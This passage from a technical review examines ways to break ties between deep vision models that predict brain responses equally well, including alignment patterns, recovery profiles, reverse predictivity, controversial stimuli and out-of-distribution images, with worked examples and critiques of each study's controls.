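The alignment pattern of region r is a list of scores, each relative to the brain-to-brain consistency of its target region. For a model, the layer that best matches region r replaces the first person's region. Alignment pattern similarity is the Pearson correlation between the model's list and the average list from people other than the one tested.

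An invented example with four areas shows how this can separate two models that tie on V1:

| Source | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

Model B better predicts the visual system as a whole. Model A matches the pattern of V1 even though all its scores are half as high, because correlation ignores the overall level.

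In the real data, the patterns were very consistent across people and differed between regions. The main comparison used RSA because linear prediction was saturated. No model's pattern was as similar to people's patterns as those patterns were to each other, and the models with the highest scores often did not have the most brain-like patterns. The V-JEPA 2 models had low pattern similarity in most regions. Requiring a model to be equivalent to the best one on both score and pattern sharply reduced the number of candidates in most regions and eliminated V-JEPA 2 from most of them.

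Even an irrelevant criterion can shorten the list of tied models, so a shorter list alone isn't evidence for the criterion. If an irrelevant criterion keeps each of twelve tied models with a probability of one in four, about three will remain. The better evidence is that people pass the test and models don't. Measurement noise in one brain can't create the agreement between people, because the comparison is always between different people.

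The researchers also compared the patterns with anatomy, using scans of white matter in 1,065 people to estimate how densely nerve fibres connect each pair of regions. The two kinds of pattern were more alike than expected by chance in V1, V2, V3, V3B, V7 and IPS1. They were not in the other 13 regions, which include V4 and the later ventral regions, the areas of most interest to people who study object recognition.

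The intervals reflect only the choice of people, so nobody knows how much the order of the patterns would change with clips other than the 102 in the test set. Nobody has tested model recovery either, which would mean simulating all 19 regions from the layers of one network and checking whether that network gets the most similar pattern. Without this check, a model's failure might be due to the scanner blurring neighbouring regions together, which the model doesn't do.

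### Which dimensions of the response a model recovers

Two models can also predict a region equally accurately but get different parts of its response right. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) look for such differences within a single region. They treat the response to each image as a point in a space defined by the region's voxels. A dimension of this space is a pattern across the voxels that can vary in strength from image to image.

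They first find the dimensions that recur when the same person sees the same images again. They split the presentations of each image into two random halves, average each half, and predict one from the other with a ridge regression that may use only a few dimensions. They do this in both directions for 20 random splits. A dimension $u_j$ that the regressions recover consistently gets a high weight $\omega_j$. They then predict the same voxels from a network, or from another person's brain, and measure how much of each dimension lies within the space that the predictions span. This coverage $c_j$ is 1 if the dimension lies entirely within that space and 0 if it is at right angles to it. For the k most reproducible dimensions, the weighted coverage is

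$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\omega_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\omega_j}$$

If the first three dimensions have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and coverages of 1, 0.5 and 0, the weighted mean coverage is 1 for the first dimension alone, 0.80 for the first two and 0.67 for all three. The recovery profile is the series of these values for the first k dimensions, with k from 1 to 10, and its mean summarises it in one number.

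Nakamura and colleagues used V1 to V4 responses to the 515 photographs that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen three times. On average, three dimensions carried 89% of the weight. Other people's brains covered 0.96 of the first dimension and 0.87 of the first ten. The researchers then compared trained and randomly initialised versions of four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B/16) separately for every person, hemisphere and part of an area.

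In 29 of these 448 comparisons, the trained and random versions had prediction accuracies within 0.01 of each other. Their accuracies differed by 0.002 on average, but the trained version's mean profile was higher by 0.149 (interval 0.100 to 0.199). When two people's brains predicted a third person's about equally well, their profiles differed by less than 0.035 nine times out of ten. The trained and random networks differed by more than 0.035 in 23 of the 29 pairs, and the trained network had the higher profile in 21 of them.

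The paper checks for noise in several ways. Rebuilding the reference from halves balanced across scanning sessions left the overall difference between trained and random networks at 0.214. The profile means of random networks varied by only 0.027 between starting weights. Shuffled responses and random dimensions gave low coverage. The strongest principal components of the region's own responses covered only 0.43 of the reference, while other brains covered 0.85, so the method does more than pick out whatever varies most.

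The number of dimensions in the regression matters more. Relative to a typical other brain, trained networks scored 0.83 and random ones 0.59 when cross-validation chose the number of dimensions. With two dimensions for every network, the scores were 0.96 and 0.80, so about a third of the original gap between trained and random networks seems to come from how many dimensions each network's regression kept.

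Telling a trained network from a random one is the easiest distinction in this field, and ordinary accuracy was nearly equal for the two in only 29 of 448 cases. Separating two good trained networks is harder, and these results don't establish that recovery profiles can do it. The controls also don't include recovery of a known model. A dimension can lie within the space of the predictions even when the predictions along it are poor, so the researchers advise reading the profile together with the accuracy.

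### Predicting the network from the neurons

Thobani and colleagues found that regression from brain to network separated networks that looked alike when the regression ran from network to brain. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), Muzellec and Kar used brain-to-network prediction as a measure for monkey IT. The networks predicted about 50% of the variance in IT responses, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' units. The recordings came from 288 sites in two macaques, according to *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025). York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the monkeys saw 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, plus 300 versions of the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings.

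Muzellec and Kar use the measure to sort a network's units into "common" ones, which the neurons predict well, and "unique" ones, which they don't. The common units also predicted behaviour better than the unique ones. This split can help separate tied models, because two networks with the same ordinary score may have very different shares of unique units. The training objective, training on deliberately misleading images and the number of features all affected the measure.

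The asymmetry could be an effect of recording too few neurons. Suppose a layer and a brain area carry exactly the same 100 independent features, all equally strong, and an experimenter records 50 noiseless neurons that each mix the features differently. The layer would predict every neuron perfectly, but the neurons would predict only half of the layer's variance, because 50 measurements can't determine 100 independent features. Half of the layer's variance would then seem to be missing from the brain area, even though both carry the same features.

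As a control, Muzellec and Kar showed that the two monkeys' neurons predicted each other equally well in both directions. But in the invented case, 50 neurons from either monkey would also predict 50 from the other equally well, though only about half as well as the layer does. The control therefore rules out a fault in the regression but not the effect of sampling. A stronger control would be to record a few hundred units from a second copy of the network, add realistic noise and use them to predict the first copy. If they also predicted it poorly, a low score for the brain would not be evidence of a mismatch.

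Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show how strongly a layer's dimensionality affects the measure. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs without labels, and added a penalty that controlled how steeply the variance falls from one principal component to the next. If the variance of component i is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, a larger α concentrates the variance in fewer components. They compared the networks with responses of 168 IT sites to 3,200 images. With the steepest spectra, the variance that the neurons explained in the network rose from 12% to 29%, while the layer's effective dimensionality fell. The variance that the network explained in the neurons also fell. To combine the two percentages, F for the usual direction and R for the reverse, they use the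 harmonic mean

$$\frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

which is close to the smaller of the two. A network with 50% in one direction and 12% in the other gets 19%. On this combined measure, their networks improved from about 20% to 31%.

Noise is a minor concern in these recordings because they are averages of 50 presentations at sites with a reliability above 0.7. The improvement is harder to interpret. Concentrating a layer's variance may make it more like IT, as the researchers suggest, but it may also remove weak features that 168 sites could never have predicted, whether or not the rest of IT contains them. Researchers using reverse predictivity to break a tie should therefore also compare the effective dimensionality of the tied layers.

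### Images on which the models disagree

More analysis can't help much if the models make nearly the same predictions for every image in the experiment. If two models predict responses $f_A$ and $f_B$ to an image, the recording has noise of variance σ², and model A is right, the image raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of A by an average of

$$\frac{(f_A - f_B)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With a noise standard deviation of 2, an image on which two models' predictions differ by 0.2 adds an average of 0.005 to the natural log of the odds, and an image on which they differ by 1 adds 0.125. This amount grows with the square of the difference, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 600 images of the first kind or 24 of the second.

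Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues call images that make models disagree controversial stimuli. Kriegeskorte describes their 2020 experiment with digits in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*. People and networks read ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, so those digits can't be used to tell the networks apart. For each pair of models and each pair of digits, such as 3 and 7, Golan created an image that one model confidently classified as the first digit and the other as the second. People then said which digit they saw.

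The experiment compared discriminative models, which look for the features that distinguish one digit from another, with generative models, which represent the ways each digit can look and find the digit that best explains the image. The two theories tie on ordinary digits, but the controversial images separated them because purely discriminative models could not explain people's judgments of those images. Kriegeskorte concludes that human vision combines the two kinds of computation.

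If one model classifies a controversial image as a 3 and another classifies it as a 7, at least one must be wrong, and both are wrong if people see neither digit. Kriegeskorte says that all the current models usually turn out to be wrong, although some are clearly less wrong than others. A review by Golan, Heiko Schütt and Kriegeskorte, announced in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), connects the approach to Bayesian optimal experimental design, which picks the experiment expected to be most informative about which hypothesis is right.

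Synthetic images have a drawback, because a brain's response to a strange pattern may not reveal much about ordinary vision. Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Let's disagree to agree*, search for disagreement among natural photographs instead. They collected 1,355 vision models and computed for each image

$$p = \frac{\sum_j T_j^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and $T_j$ is the number that put the image in category j. This is the probability that two randomly chosen models agree. If five of ten models see a dog and five a cat, it is 0.44. Cheung and colleagues picked the 1,000 images with the lowest agreement from ImageNet's validation set, and another 1,000 from ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs. Models agreed less on these images at every level of accuracy. On some ObjectNet photographs, even the most accurate models disagreed strongly.

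They also designed images by hand to target one architectural difference. Convolutional layers cover only neighbouring points, while a transformer's attention layers combine distant ones, so pictures of squares at random distances from one another should affect the two differently. On these pictures, CKA separated 100 convolutional models from 100 attention models much better than it did on ImageNet photographs.

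Neither result involves brain data. Cheung and colleagues propose their images for future recordings, but images for that purpose would need to be chosen by a different criterion. Two networks can give an image different labels and still predict the same response in IT, because the label depends on the last layers and the IT prediction usually comes from an earlier one. To separate models of IT, experimenters need images for which the fitted encoding models predict different responses. They should also fix the regression weights before they choose the images. If they refit the weights on the new responses, each model's predictions can move toward those responses, and much of the disagreement may disappear.

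Choosing images by the models' predictions doesn't bias the comparison, as long as experimenters choose them before seeing the brain's responses to them. These images also make a recovery test unusually simple, because experimenters can simulate responses from each model in turn and count how many images they need before that model scores highest. However, the ranking applies to images of this kind, and a model that scores highest on them may not predict responses to ordinary photographs better.

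*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) applies a related idea to fMRI. It uses data from the Natural Scenes Dataset to test encoding models of three areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies and scenes. The researchers make changes to a picture that are calculated to alter the model's predicted response but, according to a pilot experiment, are too small for people to notice. If a model then predicts that the face area will respond strongly to a picture of a house, the model is almost certainly wrong. The changes shifted predictions in directions that make sense for the area when the encoding models were built on networks trained to resist misleading images, but not when they were built on standard networks. Nobody knows how voxels respond to the altered pictures, so the test relies on earlier findings about each area.

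### Images unlike the training set

A less targeted approach is to record responses to images unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, without choosing them for disagreement between models. The eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, for example, also viewed 284 synthetic images.

Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, compared 70 ImageNet networks with early visual areas (V1 and V2) and later ventral areas (V4 and IT), using responses to natural and synthetic images. They asked whether the networks that resembled the brain more were also better at recognising unusual images. Accurate networks tend to do better on unusual images anyway, so they used effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on unusual images beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. For example, if networks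 with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 40% on unusual images, one that gets 48% has an effective robustness of 8 percentage points.

In V1 and V2, networks that were more robust to changes in texture were consistently more similar to the brain, whether the researchers measured similarity with natural or synthetic images. In V4 and IT, this relationship appeared only with synthetic images.

One explanation is that natural photographs make the networks look alike in the later areas, while synthetic images reveal differences that matter for recognition. Synthetic images would then be a good way to break ties in IT, where ties are most common. But the result is a correlation across 70 networks, reported in a conference abstract without effect sizes. The highly robust networks may also share something else, such as their training method. Nakamura and colleagues, who used both sets of recordings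 to check their recovery profiles, note that the responses were also preprocessed differently in the two sets.

The researchers also found that, on the synthetic images, a transformer with random weights had a high recovery score relative to other people's brains, although trained networks still did well. They suggest that such images may interact strongly with an architecture's built-in tendencies. A network could therefore score highest on unusual images because of its architecture rather than anything it has learned. Scoring a randomly initialised copy of every candidate on the same images shows how much of each score the architecture alone provides.

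### When a stricter test is too strict

Any two systems differ somewhere, so a sufficiently demanding criterion will reject every model, possibly for reasons that have nothing to do with vision. V1 in a living brain receives feedback from higher areas and is affected by the person's attention. A network that processes each image in a single forward pass lacks both influences, so it may fail the alignment pattern test for V1 even if it correctly describes V1's response to the image itself. A network may also need extra units for a task that monkeys never perform, such as distinguishing hundreds of dog breeds. Those units lower its reverse predictivity without making the rest of the network a worse model of IT.

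The usual reply is to calibrate the criterion by comparing brains with each other. If one person's brain passes as a model of another's, the criterion doesn't require a closer match than two brains achieve. The NeuroAI Turing Test and the method of Thobani and colleagues use this principle, and alignment patterns and recovery profiles both include such a comparison. It works well for ruling out overly strict criteria like soft matching, which failed to recognise the same layer in two copies of a network.

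Calibrating the test with another person's brain works less well for V1. That person's V1 also receives feedback from higher areas, so it passes the test partly because of signals the network lacks by design. Calibration therefore shows that a brain can pass, but not that every reason for failing is important. If the claim is that a network explains the first feedforward response to an image, researchers should use data that isolate this response, such as the first spikes after the image appears, because fMRI is too slow to do so.

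Researchers can use evidence that the criterion didn't use to test whether a difference matters. In Muzellec and Kar's study, the common units predicted behaviour better than the unique ones, which suggests that their measure picks out a difference that matters. The link between effective robustness and synthetic images is similar evidence. By contrast, the differences that soft matching found between Bo and colleagues' convolutional networks and transformers hardly showed in behaviour.

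Golan, Taylor and colleagues argue in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* that an ideal model of vision should explain behaviour and brain responses both in natural conditions and in designed laboratory experiments. On that view, a failure on unnatural images counts against a model, so two models that tie on photographs but differ on controversial images aren't really tied. The argument is strong for models meant to explain vision, but someone who only needs to predict responses to photographs can ignore the failure and choose either model.
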